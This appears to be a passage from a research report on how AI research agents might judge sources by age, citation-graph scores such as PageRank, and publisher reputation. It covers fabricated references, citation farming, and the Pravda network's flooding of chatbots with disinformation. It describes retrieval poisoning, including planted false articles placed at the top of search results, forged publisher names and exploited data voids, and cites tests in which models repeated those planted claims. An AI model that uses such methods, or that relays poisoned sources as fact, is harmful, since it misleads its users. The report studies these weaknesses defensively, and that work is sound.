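These half-lives overstate how quickly conclusions become false. Some changes to NICE's COVID-19 advice only repaired links or clarified wording. Updates to systematic reviews published by Cochrane change the results and conclusions in only 3% to 9% of cases, according to *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results*.

The American College of Cardiology's *Study Assesses Strength of Clinical Practice Guidelines Over Time* (2014) reports research by Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues on 619 recommendations of the strongest class in heart specialists' guidelines. The next edition kept 80% of them, downgraded or reversed 9.2% and left out 10.8%. The odds of a recommendation not being kept were about three times as high if it rested on expert opinion as if it rested on several randomised trials. An agent can often look up the evidence behind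 old advice, and that evidence may be a better guide than the publication date to whether the advice still holds.

Some old medical advice was wrong from the start. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam et al., 2019) found medical reversals in 396 of 3,017 trials, or 13%. In a medical reversal, a trial shows that an existing practice is no better than a lesser or earlier one. The share was 24% among the 1,644 trials of established practices, since the other 1,373 trials tested new treatments and could not produce a reversal.

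A similar search of cancer journals, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, found 64 reversals among 1,542 trials, or 4%. This share is lower partly because cancer trials more often test new treatments. Of the 495 trials that tested established treatments, 13% were reversals. Neither share applies to medical practice as a whole, because researchers are more likely to test practices they doubt.

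One of the 396 reversals concerned compression stockings, which doctors had used since the 1930s. National guidelines recommended them for preventing blood clots after a stroke, although few trials had tested them in those patients. A 2009 trial found clots in 10% of patients with thigh-length stockings and 10.5% of those without. Patients who wore the stockings also had more adverse events. Long use was little evidence that the stockings worked, just as a web page's age is little evidence that it is accurate if nobody has checked it.

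### Calculating a waiting period

A simple model shows how to balance the falsehoods that a waiting period avoids against the outdated information it lets in. Suppose a share q of new items is false, people remove false items at a rate h, and true items become obsolete at a rate k. If the agent uses only items of age t, its approximate loss is

L(t) = q·e^(−ht) + 1 − e^(−kt).

The first term is the share of false items that nobody has removed yet, and the rest is the chance that an item has become obsolete. Waiting reduces the first and increases the second. The loss stops falling when the two effects are equal:

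qh·e^(−ht) = k·e^(−kt).

Solving for t gives the best waiting period:

t = ln(qh/k) / (h − k), if h and qh are both greater than k.

If h > k but qh ≤ k, new items become obsolete faster than waiting removes false ones, and the agent should not wait at all.

Suppose 20% of new items are false and people remove them at a rate of 0.5 a day. For a slow-moving subject (k = 0.001 a day), the best wait before using a new item is about 9 days, which cuts the loss from 20% to 1.1%. For a fast-moving subject (k = 0.05 a day), the best wait is about 1.5 days and cuts the loss only to 16.7%. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the share of false items or their removal rate for ordinary web pages.

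With the same q and h, the measured rates for medicine give similar waits. McFarlane and colleagues' rate for COVID-19 drug advice, 0.0019 a day, gives about 8 days, and the rate for systematic reviews gives about 11. The wait changes little because k appears inside a logarithm. The next table, which assumes that 20% of new items are false, shows that the speed of checking matters much more.

| Situation | Removal rate h | Obsolescence rate k | Best wait | Loss at the best wait | Loss with a five-year wait |
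|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast checking, slow-moving subject | 0.5 a day | 0.001 a day | 9 days | 1% | 84% |
| Fast checking, fast-moving subject | 0.5 a day | 0.05 a day | 1.5 days | 17% | Nearly 100% |
| Slow checking, systematic reviews | 0.02 a day | 0.126 a year | 4 months | 6% | 47% |
| Very slow checking, systematic reviews | 0.2 a year | 0.126 a year | None | 20% | 54% |
| Very slow checking, very stable subject | 0.2 a year | 0.01 a year | 7 years | 12% | 12% |

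The removal rate of 0.2 a year comes from the first section, which used it for false claims on the web. At that rate, a preference for old sources would make an agent's medical answers worse, because the advice would go out of date faster than anyone removed the errors. A long wait makes sense only in the last row, which might describe ancient history or established mathematics.

The formula counts an item twice if it is both false and out of date. It also measures the false items as a share of all the original items, though some are gone by the time the agent looks. Correcting both problems changes the first two waits only slightly, to 9.7 and 1.6 days.

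Assuming a constant removal rate is a more serious simplification. If some false claims are harder to catch than others, as some malicious packages were, the later part of a long wait helps less than the formula implies.

The formula also treats a false answer and an outdated one as equally bad. If a false answer is c times as harmful as an outdated one, c multiplies q in both the loss and the waiting time. With c = 5, the best wait for the fast-moving subject rises from 1.5 days to about 5 days. The longer wait might suit an agent that reads news about a company before trading its shares, since a planted story could cost far more than a late one. In medicine, outdated advice can be as dangerous as a new falsehood, which is a reason to keep c close to one.

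## Citation ranking and whose work a preference for age leaves out

A 2015 guideline that recent guidelines still cite is probably safer to use than one that everybody has stopped citing. An agent can detect this difference with a citation-graph signal, which scores documents by their incoming links or citations. The score often favours old documents, even though its formula contains no dates, because they have had more time to collect citations.

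### How PageRank works

Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, published the best-known score of this kind, PageRank, in 1998 to rank web pages. Maslov and Redner (2009), in *Promise and Pitfalls of Extending Google's PageRank Algorithm to Citation Networks*, explain it by imagining a reader who moves from document to document. At each step the reader follows a random reference from the current document with probability α, and otherwise gets bored and jumps to a random document in the collection. A document's PageRank is the share of time the reader spends there in the long run. For document i in a collection of N documents, it is

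p(i) = α × Σ p(j)/k(j) + α × D/N + (1 − α)/N.

The sum covers every document j that cites i, and k(j) is the number of references in j. A citation therefore counts for more if it comes from a document with a high score and a short reference list. D is the combined score of all documents without references, from which the reader can only jump at random. The last term covers the random jumps a reader makes out of boredom. For web pages α is usually 0.85, on the assumption that people follow about six links before they give up. Maslov and Redner recommend 0.5 for scientific papers, which corresponds to following about two references.

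Suppose document A is ten years old and has no references, B is five years old and cites A, and C is new and cites both. Each starts with a score of 1/3, and α is 0.5. In the first step, every document gets 1/6 from bored readers and 1/18 as its share of A's score, for a total of 0.222. B also gets a quarter of C's score, since half of C's readers follow a reference and half of those choose B. A gets the same from C, plus half of B's score. Repeating the calculation soon brings the scores to fixed values.

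| Step | A (ten years old) | B (five years old) | C (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.472 | 0.306 | 0.222 |
| 2 | 0.454 | 0.301 | 0.245 |
| Final | 0.455 | 0.303 | 0.242 |

The final ranking matches the order of age. C might be the best of the three, but it can't score higher until someone writes a document that cites it.

### Why old papers usually score higher

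Old papers have had more time to collect citations, and papers with many citations attract still more. Papers also normally cite only earlier work, so a reader who follows references finds older and older papers.

In *Identification of milestone papers through time-balanced network centrality*, Mariani, Medo and Zhang (2016) measured age bias in rankings of 449,935 papers that the American Physical Society published between 1893 and 2009. They sorted the papers by age into 40 equal groups. Without age bias, each group would have held about 112 places in the top 1% of a ranking. Under PageRank, the oldest group held 4.62 times that number and the newest group held none. By their overall measure, PageRank was about twice as biased by age as a simple citation count.

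The newest group probably covered only about six months, since the society's journals added roughly 145,000 papers over the next seven years. Its papers had hardly had time to attract citations, which helps explain the group's result. But the bias also affected much older papers, as the most recent one in PageRank's top 15 was already 28 years old.

In *Early identification of important patents through network centrality*, Mariani, Medo and Lafond (2017) studied 6.2 million US patents from 1926 to 2010. New patents again ranked poorly, but the very oldest were not the most favoured, because later patents cited them less. One possible reason is that people are more likely to cite patents they can find electronically.

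The web differs from both because site owners can add links to old pages. If A's owner added a link to C in the example above, C's score would rise from 0.24 to 0.36, almost level with A's 0.38. Mariani, Medo and Zhang (2015), in *Ranking nodes in growing networks*, simulated networks of 10,000 items in which old items kept adding links. Only old items reached the top 1% when items stayed attractive for a long time, but recent items made up most of the top 1% when attractiveness faded quickly.

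It is therefore unclear how much of the web's link ranking is a preference for age. Visokay and colleagues found a lower share of AI text on well-linked sites, which could mean that links help identify careful publishers, or just that those sites have more pages from before ChatGPT.

### Two corrections for age

The first correction, CiteRank, changes where the imaginary reader starts. Walker, Xie and colleagues, in *Ranking Scientific Publications Using a Simple Model of Network Traffic*, argue that researchers usually begin with a recent paper and follow its references back. CiteRank therefore chooses each starting paper with a probability proportional to

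e^(−age/τ).

The τ that best predicted which papers would receive new citations was 2.6 years for physics journals and one year for a collection of preprints. With a τ of 2.6 years, the reader is about 47 times as likely to start at a new paper as at a ten-year-old one.

In the three-document example, CiteRank gives A a score of 0.29, B 0.23 and C 0.48, so C ranks first even though nobody has cited it. Favoring new documents may be sensible for predicting what researchers will read next, but it also raises the scores of newly planted pages, which is a problem for an agent trying to avoid them.

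Rescaled PageRank, which Mariani and colleagues introduced in their 2016 study of physics papers, instead compares each paper with others of similar age. It uses the z-score

R = (p − μ)/σ,

where p is the paper's PageRank, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the 1,000 papers published closest to it in time. Take an old paper that scores 8, among peers that average 6 with a standard deviation of 2. Its rescaled score is (8 − 6)/2, or 1. A new paper that scores 3, among peers that average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, gets (3 − 1)/0.5, or 4. PageRank puts the old paper far ahead, while the rescaled score puts the new one first because it stands out much more from its peers.

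The formula has to divide by the standard deviation because the spread of scores also varies with age. When the researchers divided each score only by the average for its age, a strong bias towards old papers remained. With the full formula, the top 1% was spread across the age groups about as evenly as a random selection. CiteRank removed most of PageRank's bias, but its ranking was still clearly uneven.

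### How early the corrected score finds important work

Mariani and colleagues tested the scores on 87 papers that the editors of *Physical Review Letters* had chosen as milestones. They reconstructed the rankings for each year after a milestone appeared. Rescaled PageRank ranked the milestones better than ordinary PageRank until the papers were 15 to 18 years old. CiteRank did slightly better than rescaled PageRank for the first six years but then fell well behind.

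Mariani, Medo and Lafond tested four ranking scores on patents for 77 inventions that experts considered historically significant. For each score, they divided a patent's rank by the best rank that any of the four gave it, so a score that was always the best would average 1. One year after issue, rescaled PageRank averaged 1.6 and PageRank 20.8. The gap closed after 12 years. This measure only compares the scores with one another, so an average of 1.6 does not mean that rescaled PageRank already ranked the important patents near the top.

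Both tests also benefit from hindsight. An agent using rescaled PageRank today would also see new papers whose early burst of citations later fades, and the physics study did not count these false alarms. The score is likely to undervalue papers that go unnoticed for decades.

A test of this kind can even make age look like a sign of quality. *Unbiased evaluation of ranking metrics reveals consistent performance in science and technology* (Xu, Mariani and colleagues, 2020) ranked 829,708 particle-physics papers by age alone, oldest first. The top 1% of this list contained 70% of the field's 310 recognised milestones, more than the top 1% under any citation score, because 74% of the milestones were among the oldest 2.5% of papers. A designer who tested an age filter on sources that experts already admire could get an equally misleading result.

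Xu and colleagues then reduced a score's credit for milestones from any age group it over-represented. Across two sets of physics papers and one of patents, rescaled PageRank and a close variant did best, averaging 98% of the best result on each set. Ordinary PageRank averaged 57%.

### Newcomers and young fields

A cut-off date excludes everything by a researcher who started publishing after it, however careful the work. Ordinary PageRank includes newcomers but can take more than a decade to recognise them, as the milestone tests show, and the delay may affect their careers. Liao, Mariani and colleagues (2017), in *Ranking in evolving complex networks*, point out that rankings influence what people read and who gets research funding. If agents mostly show people older papers, those papers will probably attract more citations and rise further in the rankings.

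A preference for older sources also puts young fields at a disadvantage. A five-year minimum age would exclude every study of commercial research agents, which have existed only since late 2024. Citation scores also depend on how much a field cites. According to Maslov and Redner, an average paper receives about six citations in the life sciences, three in physics and less than one in mathematics.

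In *Quantifying and suppressing ranking bias in a large citation network*, Vaccario, Medo and colleagues (2017) ranked 18.2 million papers from 19 fields and found that correcting for age does not remove the differences between fields. Environmental science was over-represented in the top 1% under PageRank, with or without the age correction, apparently because its papers received about twice as many citations as those in other fields. They recommend comparing each paper with 1,000 others of similar age in the same field, which removed most but not all of the bias.

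That correction would help least in a young field. If the field had only a few hundred papers, the comparison group would include all of them, and the earliest papers would regain their advantage over the newest.

### Languages and regions that came online late

The first .com address dates from 1985, but addresses written entirely in Arabic script became possible only in 2010. Loth and colleagues' credibility score gives a site full credit for age at twenty years, so no Arabic-script address can earn full credit before 2030. A rule about site age can therefore disadvantage a group of publishers for reasons unrelated to accuracy. This example doesn't show how many good sources an agent would miss, because many Arabic-language publishers used Latin-script addresses before 2010.

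The same problem can affect older material. If people cite what they can find electronically, as may have happened with patents, a region whose newspapers and journals went online late will have fewer links to its work, whenever that work was published. An archive from 1970 that a library scanned last year has a new web address and few incoming links.

Citation scores also favour countries with many researchers. *Citation Cliques in Low Impact Journals* (2026) notes that researchers tend to cite work from their own country, which raises citation counts most in large scientific systems such as China's. Equally good work from a small country has fewer researchers at home to cite it. A country does not need a long history of publishing to benefit, as China's example shows.

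### Old prejudices

In 1968 the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual listed homosexuality as a mental disorder. The association removed the diagnosis in 1973, but papers written under the old definition remain in the literature. An age filter would treat them as safe, and they have had more than fifty years to collect citations.

Other prejudices are harder to see because they affect who took part in the research. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration advised companies that early drug trials should exclude women who could become pregnant, and it reversed this advice only in 1993. Results from a trial in those years may be accurately reported but provide little evidence of how the drug affects women. An agent that preferred older trials would be more likely to apply results from men to everyone.

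The odds formula in the first section implies that age is evidence of truth only where people remove false claims faster than true ones. If a profession excluded the people its claims were about, a false claim could stay in textbooks for decades with few challenges.

Rescaled PageRank does not solve this problem. It compares a 1968 paper with other papers from around 1968, so a prejudice that most of them share will not make any one of them stand out. An agent has to look for later criticism, including criticism from the people the old work described.

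### What a citation shows

The case for citation scores is that they can reflect scrutiny by people who know the subject. A citation shows that at least one other author considered a document worth mentioning, whereas an old web page may have had no readers. Mariani, Medo and Lafond mention earlier research which found that important patents received about 50% more citations than others.

Which documents cite a work also matters. When Mariani, Medo and Lafond randomly changed which patents cited which, but kept the number of citations each patent received over time, PageRank lost its advantage over simple counting. In Maslov and Redner's example from physics, John Slater's 1929 paper on complex spectra had only 114 citations in the society's journals because its method became so standard that physicists stopped citing the original. It ranked 1,853rd by number of citations but ninth by PageRank.

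Authors do not always check what they cite. Walker and colleagues estimate that a typical researcher follows only about one citation link from the paper they start with, which suggests that many authors copy references from the first paper they read. When ten papers copy a reference from the same list, the cited work has received little more scrutiny than if one paper had cited it.

A citation can also be a criticism. In 2010 *The Lancet* retracted Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking a childhood vaccine to autism, but authors still cite it, often as an example of bad research. PageRank counts these citations as endorsements. An agent should therefore check whether the journal has retracted a paper and read a few of the passages that cite it.

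### References to papers that do not exist

Some recent citations are not evidence that anyone scrutinized the cited paper, because that paper does not exist. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that Maxim Topaz and colleagues checked references in nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers.

| Period | Papers with at least one invented reference |
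|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The audit could not determine the causes, but it mentions careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake research papers. It found 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000. That is too few to distort citation scores across medicine, though it may matter for a topic with few papers. The true number is probably higher, because the audit left out references without a PubMed identifier. According to Practical Neurology, it also did not estimate how many invented references it missed.

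*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) gives a far larger figure. It covers preprints in several sciences as well as journal papers, and estimates that about 147,000 invented references appeared in 2025, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). The estimate is based on how far the share of references that match no known work had risen above its level before language models, not on identifying each invented reference, so other causes of bad references could affect it.

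Invented references also appear in computer science papers. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, and half of them came from the most recent conference. At a computing-education conference, confirmed invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, according to *Testing Our Foundations* (2026).

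A citation to an invented title credits no real document, so it distorts a ranking less than a bought citation does. But some invented references combine a real title with the wrong authors, and a database that matched them carelessly could credit the wrong people. *GhostCite* (2026) warns that databases may also add the invented papers as if they existed. Someone could then publish a false document under a title that already had citations.

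Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remained uncorrected. An agent can at least open each cited source and check that it exists and supports the claim.

### Manufactured citations

People also manufacture links and citations. Site owners buy links or acquire them by taking over an expired domain, and researchers can pay services to raise their citation counts on Google Scholar. *Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (2026) cites an estimate that up to 16% of authors in one dataset may have manipulated reference lists to some degree. Groups of authors sometimes agree to cite one another. *From Content Creation to Citation Inflation* (2025) describes AI-generated papers on ResearchGate, a social network for academics, that disproportionately cited one researcher.

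Some of these citations are invisible to human readers. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) describes references in white text, which only software can detect, and references that publishers send to citation databases but leave out of the paper. An agent can catch the second kind by comparing the database record with the paper's reference list.

PageRank offers some protection, because citations from obscure papers carry little weight. But a citation carries more weight when the citing paper has fewer references. Suppose an uncited paper has a score of b, and a fraudster posts 20 fake papers that all cite a previously uncited target. If each fake has 30 references, the target's score rises from b to about 1.3b. If each cites only the target, it rises to 11b. Papers with a single reference are easy to spot, but a system that uses only the scores would miss them.

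The age corrections that give new papers a fair chance also make fraud easier. CiteRank sends more readers to the fake papers because they are new, so their citations carry more weight. Rescaled PageRank makes a small increase in PageRank count for more when the paper being promoted is new. In the earlier example, adding 1.5 to the new paper's PageRank would raise its rescaled score by 3, while the same addition would raise the old paper's by only 0.75.

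An agent could reduce this risk without returning to a preference for age by checking how many independent people cite a new document. *Citation Cliques in Low Impact Journals* describes one such measure, the number of authors who account for half of a researcher's citations. If three people supply half of someone's 200 citations, the total is a poor guide to how many others have examined the work. A low number can be innocent in a small field, so it is a reason to read the citing papers before deciding whether to trust the source.

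## Publisher identity, reputation and signed origin

A new article has no citations and no record of survival, but an agent can judge it by its publisher's record from the first day. Suppose a newspaper prints 60% of the true stories on its subject and 2% of the false ones. By Bayes' rule, finding a story there multiplies the odds that it is true by

P(printed | true) / P(printed | false) = 0.60 / 0.02 = 30.

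In the first section's more realistic example, twenty years of survival only doubled the odds. Both sets of figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a publisher's identity can be much stronger evidence than age. By the same formula, a site that repeats true and false stories equally often has a ratio of 1, so its articles are no evidence, however many copies exist. The method works only if the agent knows the publisher's real identity and record, and acts on them.

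### The Pravda network and two audits

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites run from Moscow that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, it started in April 2022 and grew to cover 49 countries in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, counted more than 3.6 million articles published by the network in one year and concluded that it seemed to target chatbots more than human readers.

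In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network. Sadeghi (2025) writes in *AI and Data Voids* that the chatbots repeated the claims as fact a third of the time. Sadeghi is an editor at NewsGuard, which sells AI developers a product for blocking such claims.

An audit the next month found far less. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in a Harvard journal on misinformation, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used it to support the claim.

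Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's own test, so the difference in topics explains only part of the gap. NewsGuard also tested more chatbots, including ones from Mistral, Meta and You.com. The audit used plain questions such as "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", whereas Alyukov and colleagues say NewsGuard's prompts were obscure and designed to get past safety filters. They also say NewsGuard counted some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation, which conflicts with Sadeghi's account. NewsGuard did not publish its full list of prompts or its scoring rules, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute.

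The audit's 416 answers contain little more information than 52 would (four chatbots times 13 questions), because the chatbots other than Gemini rarely changed their answers when asked again. The 5% figure also depends heavily on which questions the researchers chose, as the next table shows.

| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely reported claims, such as NATO forces fighting in Ukraine | 3 | 96 | 0 |
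| NewsGuard's questions | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Obscure claims that only pro-Kremlin sites carried | 5 | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause was data voids, which are questions with few reliable sources, so unreliable ones fill the results. They argue that if the network had successfully "groomed" the chatbots by flooding the web, its sites would also have turned up on well-known topics.

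But the two explanations are compatible. A network that republishes everything in dozens of languages will often be the only source on an obscure claim, and an agent that finds only that source faces the same problem whether or not anyone planned it.

Most of the 21 false answers had no visible link to the Pravda network, since Gemini gave 14 of them and never cited a Pravda site. Blocking those sites would therefore have prevented few of the errors, unless Gemini was using them without citing them. NewsGuard similarly found in May 2025 that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated Russian disinformation from other outlets.

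### Later audits

Newer studies confirm that results depend heavily on the choice of topic and language. The Global Disinformation Index chose topics with little mainstream coverage for its study *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers and repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% and 71% of them, respectively. These figures are not comparable with the audit's 5%, because they include contested claims as well as false ones and cover only topics where the researchers expected problems.

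*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) covers 18,263 answers from four AI assistants, collected during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. The share did not rise as the election approached, so the researchers mainly attribute the citations to how the assistants retrieve sources. An answer can cite a source while rejecting its claim, so these percentages do not measure how often the assistants misled users.

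The think tank Demos studied 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outlet under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), which summarises the study, about one answer in six supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning where they came from, and 52% rebutted them.

A research agent reads more pages than a chatbot, so it is more likely to include a bad one. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, tested chatbots on 100 claims that fact-checkers had examined. Only about 2% of the sources GPT-5 cited had low credibility ratings, but it cited 20 sources per conversation, and 15% of its conversations included a disinformation site. Perplexity cited six per conversation, and 3.5% of its conversations did. Reasoning helped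 GPT-5 cite credible sources, which made up 86% of its rated sources in "thinking" mode and 70% otherwise.

### What an age filter would do

A minimum site age would exclude the network's newest domains, which matters because the network keeps adding them. But a three-year minimum would still admit its first sites, which are more than four and a half years old and predate ChatGPT. It would also admit the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which is at least three years old, since its founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin, died in August 2023.

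A cut-off date of 30 November 2022 would work much better against the articles themselves, because it would admit only those published in the network's first eight months. But it would also exclude every later rebuttal and almost everything about the events that many of the false claims concern.

A waiting period would give journalists time to respond. This probably helps with prominent stories, and it may be why the audit's widely reported claims never led to a Pravda citation. Waiting alone doesn't help in a data void, where nobody is preparing a rebuttal.

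In January 2025 Russian state media exploited one such void by reporting that a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen, who did not exist, had died in a missile strike in Ukraine. Before that, according to Sadeghi, the web associated the name only with an obscure 19th-century Danish American immigrant. Several chatbots repeated the story. An agent limited to older pages would have found only the immigrant, and its best answer would have been that it had no independent evidence of the death. It could not have concluded that the story was false, because the same filter would have hidden reports of a real death that week. The Danish military's denial was also new, so the useful difference between it and the Russian report was who had made each statement.

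### Whether models take account of the publisher

Tests of whether language models use this information give conflicting results. As the first section described, Schuster and colleagues found that models favoured official sources until a social media user's claim appeared twice. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

Another experiment in that study separated the number of supporters from the amount of text. When the claim appeared once with two users' names above it, the models' preferences moved by an average of 6 percentage points. When it appeared twice, once under each name, they moved by 34. The models evidently reacted more to the repeated text than to the second supporter, which is a serious weakness against a network of 150 sites that copy the same articles. Retraining one small model and instructing it to consider credibility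 removed almost 80% of the effect of repetition.

Lu and Zhang (2026) found in *The Corroboration Illusion* that the publisher made no difference. They built forecasting systems from open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 500 questions, using 17.4 million news articles. For each question, they added five false articles that favoured one outcome and varied only the publisher's name.

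| Name on the false articles | Average shift in the forecast probability |
|---|---|
| Major wire services | 0.215 |
| Obscure sites | 0.212 |
| The most frequent outlets in the collection | 0.214 |

Five balanced articles produced a shift of about 0.04, so about that much of each shift would probably have occurred anyway. Lu and Zhang conclude that the model ignores the source. Another possible explanation is that the model did not have the publisher's name when it made its forecast. The system first summarises each article as bullet points and then forecasts from the summaries, and the published instructions do not ask for the publisher's name in the summary.

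In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested agents that had to work out for themselves which sites were reliable. They generated four miniature webs with 15,476 articles on 77 invented sites, 43% of which had low credibility by design. The agents could search and read without limit. In half the runs, the experimenters put one false article at the top of the first search results.

With the false article present, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, though this was a small sample from one of the webs. True facts appeared in several articles and the false claim usually in one, so a little more reading would often have exposed it. But GPT-5 averaged 6.6 searches and page visits when the false article was present, barely more than the 6.5 it averaged without it.

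*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave models documents labelled with web addresses they knew, such as that of Encyclopaedia Britannica or a fan fiction site, and told them to ignore untrustworthy sources. When a good source and a bad one disagreed, o3 gave the good source's answer in at least 92% of cases for 11 of the 12 pairings. When the only relevant document came from a bad source, the models should have declined to answer, but o3 used the document at least 99% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro used it 37% to 71% of the time.

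The models could identify the better sources when asked. But in one case Gemini noted that a fan fiction page was not a factual source, and its summary later included a grant programme that existed only in that story.

These differences make more sense when the test conditions are side by side.

| Test | What the model knew about the publisher | Did a better source disagree? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
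| Schuster and colleagues | Name and type, next to the claim | Yes | The more official source usually won, unless the other claim appeared twice |
| Ahdritz and Kleiman, two sources | A familiar web address | Yes | o3 usually chose the better source |
| Ahdritz and Kleiman, one source | A familiar web address | No | o3 almost always used the bad source |
| Shah and Ozgur | An unfamiliar site name | Yes, if the agent kept reading | Accuracy collapsed |
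| Lu and Zhang | A name that the summary may have dropped | Not necessarily | The name made no difference |

Models do best when a familiar name is clearly visible and a better source contradicts the bad one. A data void has no better source, so it resembles the test that o3 failed almost every time. The models in these tests all date from 2025 or earlier. Current ones may do better, but GDI's results for Claude Sonnet 5 suggest that data voids remain a problem.

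### Enforcing a rule outside the model

An operator can avoid relying on the model's judgement by removing untrusted sources before the model sees them. Lu and Zhang tried an allow-list that kept only the 2,000 most frequent publishers in their collection. It blocked all the false articles under obscure names without reducing the accuracy of ordinary forecasts. But when they put the names of approved publishers on the same articles, the full effect returned, with a shift of 0.213.

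Forged names can greatly lower the ratio in the opening formula, even when the publisher is as careful as before. If attackers put the careful newspaper's name on a further 20% of false stories, the ratio drops from 30 to 0.60/0.22, or about 2.7.

An agent that fetches pages directly has some protection, because an encrypted connection confirms which domain sent the page. An agent that uses a purchased news feed or a stored collection can rely only on the publisher's name in the record, unless the supplier has checked it. Even a confirmed domain can mislead. Russian operators have invented local newspapers such as the "Boston Times", and spam has appeared on real Nvidia and university addresses (see the earlier section on old websites).

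Frequency is also a poor basis for an allow-list. The average Pravda site published about 24,000 articles in a year, while the average publisher in Lu and Zhang's collection had about 1,600 over 16 months, so Pravda sites might easily qualify if a crawler covered them. A list based on accuracy would avoid this problem, but someone has to maintain it.

GDI suggests the opposite approach, a continually updated exclusion list of sites linked to hostile states. This wouldn't exclude small honest publishers, but each new Pravda domain would get through until somebody noticed it. An operator could combine the two by using approved sites freely, blocking known bad ones, and requiring independent confirmation for everything else. In a data void, the agent would then have to report that it found no confirmation.

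### What a signature proves

A digital signature can make a publisher's name much harder to forge. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The publisher's software records who made a file, what tools they used and how the file has changed, and signs this record along with a hash of the file. A certificate from a separate company links the signing key to the publisher, and the reader's software decides whether to trust that company.

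A valid credential proves that someone with the key signed this exact file and these statements about it, but not that the statements or the article are true. The Pravda network could sign all its articles, and the signatures would correctly show their origin. That would help an agent that knew the network's record, but a newly invented newspaper with no record could also obtain a certificate in its own name.

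Signatures would also help agents detect when a website has changed hands. The buyer of an expired domain gets the address but not the previous owner's key, so they couldn't sign new articles with it. The buyer of a whole company would normally get the key too, so signatures wouldn't reveal that change of owner.

Missing credentials reveal little, because most honest publishers don't use them and anyone can remove them from a copy. A label saying that AI made something doesn't settle whether to trust it either. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, points out that people can mislead with a genuine photograph shown out of context, and that many uses of AI, such as removing a background, are harmless.

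This kind of credential is difficult to use with text. A photograph, video or PDF can hold the record inside the file. A publisher can attach a record to an article with invisible characters or in a separate file, but a research agent usually extracts only the words. Reformatting can also change the text so that it no longer matches the hash. Signed articles still seem to be rare in 2026, and Marchal and colleagues discuss signed chains of origin mainly as something to build. For now, the domain is usually the best available evidence of who published a web page.

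Wider use of signatures would have a drawback. Marchal and colleagues warn that governments or companies could use records of authorship for surveillance. A journalist in an authoritarian country may have good reason not to sign, and an agent that required signatures would exclude that journalist's work.

### Publishers with no record

Reputation puts new publishers at a disadvantage, just as age does. Vykopal and colleagues used ratings of about 8,000 domains from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news sources. An agent that accepted only well-rated domains would exclude every unrated site, including a careful local newspaper that opened last month. The newspaper could earn a rating within weeks, but a ten-year age requirement would exclude it for almost ten years.

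Asking a language model to rate the site does not solve the problem. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) cites earlier research in which models' ratings correlated much more strongly with one another (0.79) than with experts' ratings (0.50). Larger models often declined to rate little-known sites.

Eldifrawi and colleagues instead rate a site from its articles, without using its name. A language model checks each article's facts against Google results and looks for propaganda, political bias and misleading headlines. The system then gives each article the weight

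w = 1 / (year of the site's newest article − year of this article + 1).

An article from the latest year counts fully, one from the year before counts half, and one from nine years earlier counts a tenth. This gives more weight to what a site publishes now, the reverse of a preference for old sources. A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no rules, turns the weighted results into a low, medium or high rating.

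The researchers tested the system on 60 sites, 30 of them new, whose articles all appeared after the release of its language model. The system matched Media Bias/Fact Check's rating for 92% of the sites. GPT-5.5, rating them from what it already knew, matched 56%, but this is a weak baseline because the model could know little about new sites. In a separate test on the full set of about 300 sites, weighting articles by year raised accuracy from 83% to 88%. A site's rank by incoming links added almost nothing once the system had assessed the articles, although links alone might still be informative.

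Every misrated site they examined had fewer than eight articles. One had four articles from 2016 and one from 2025. The language model misjudged the 2025 article, which supplied 71% of the site's rating because it had a weight of 1 and the others had 0.1 each. A new site with three articles would therefore still be hard to rate.

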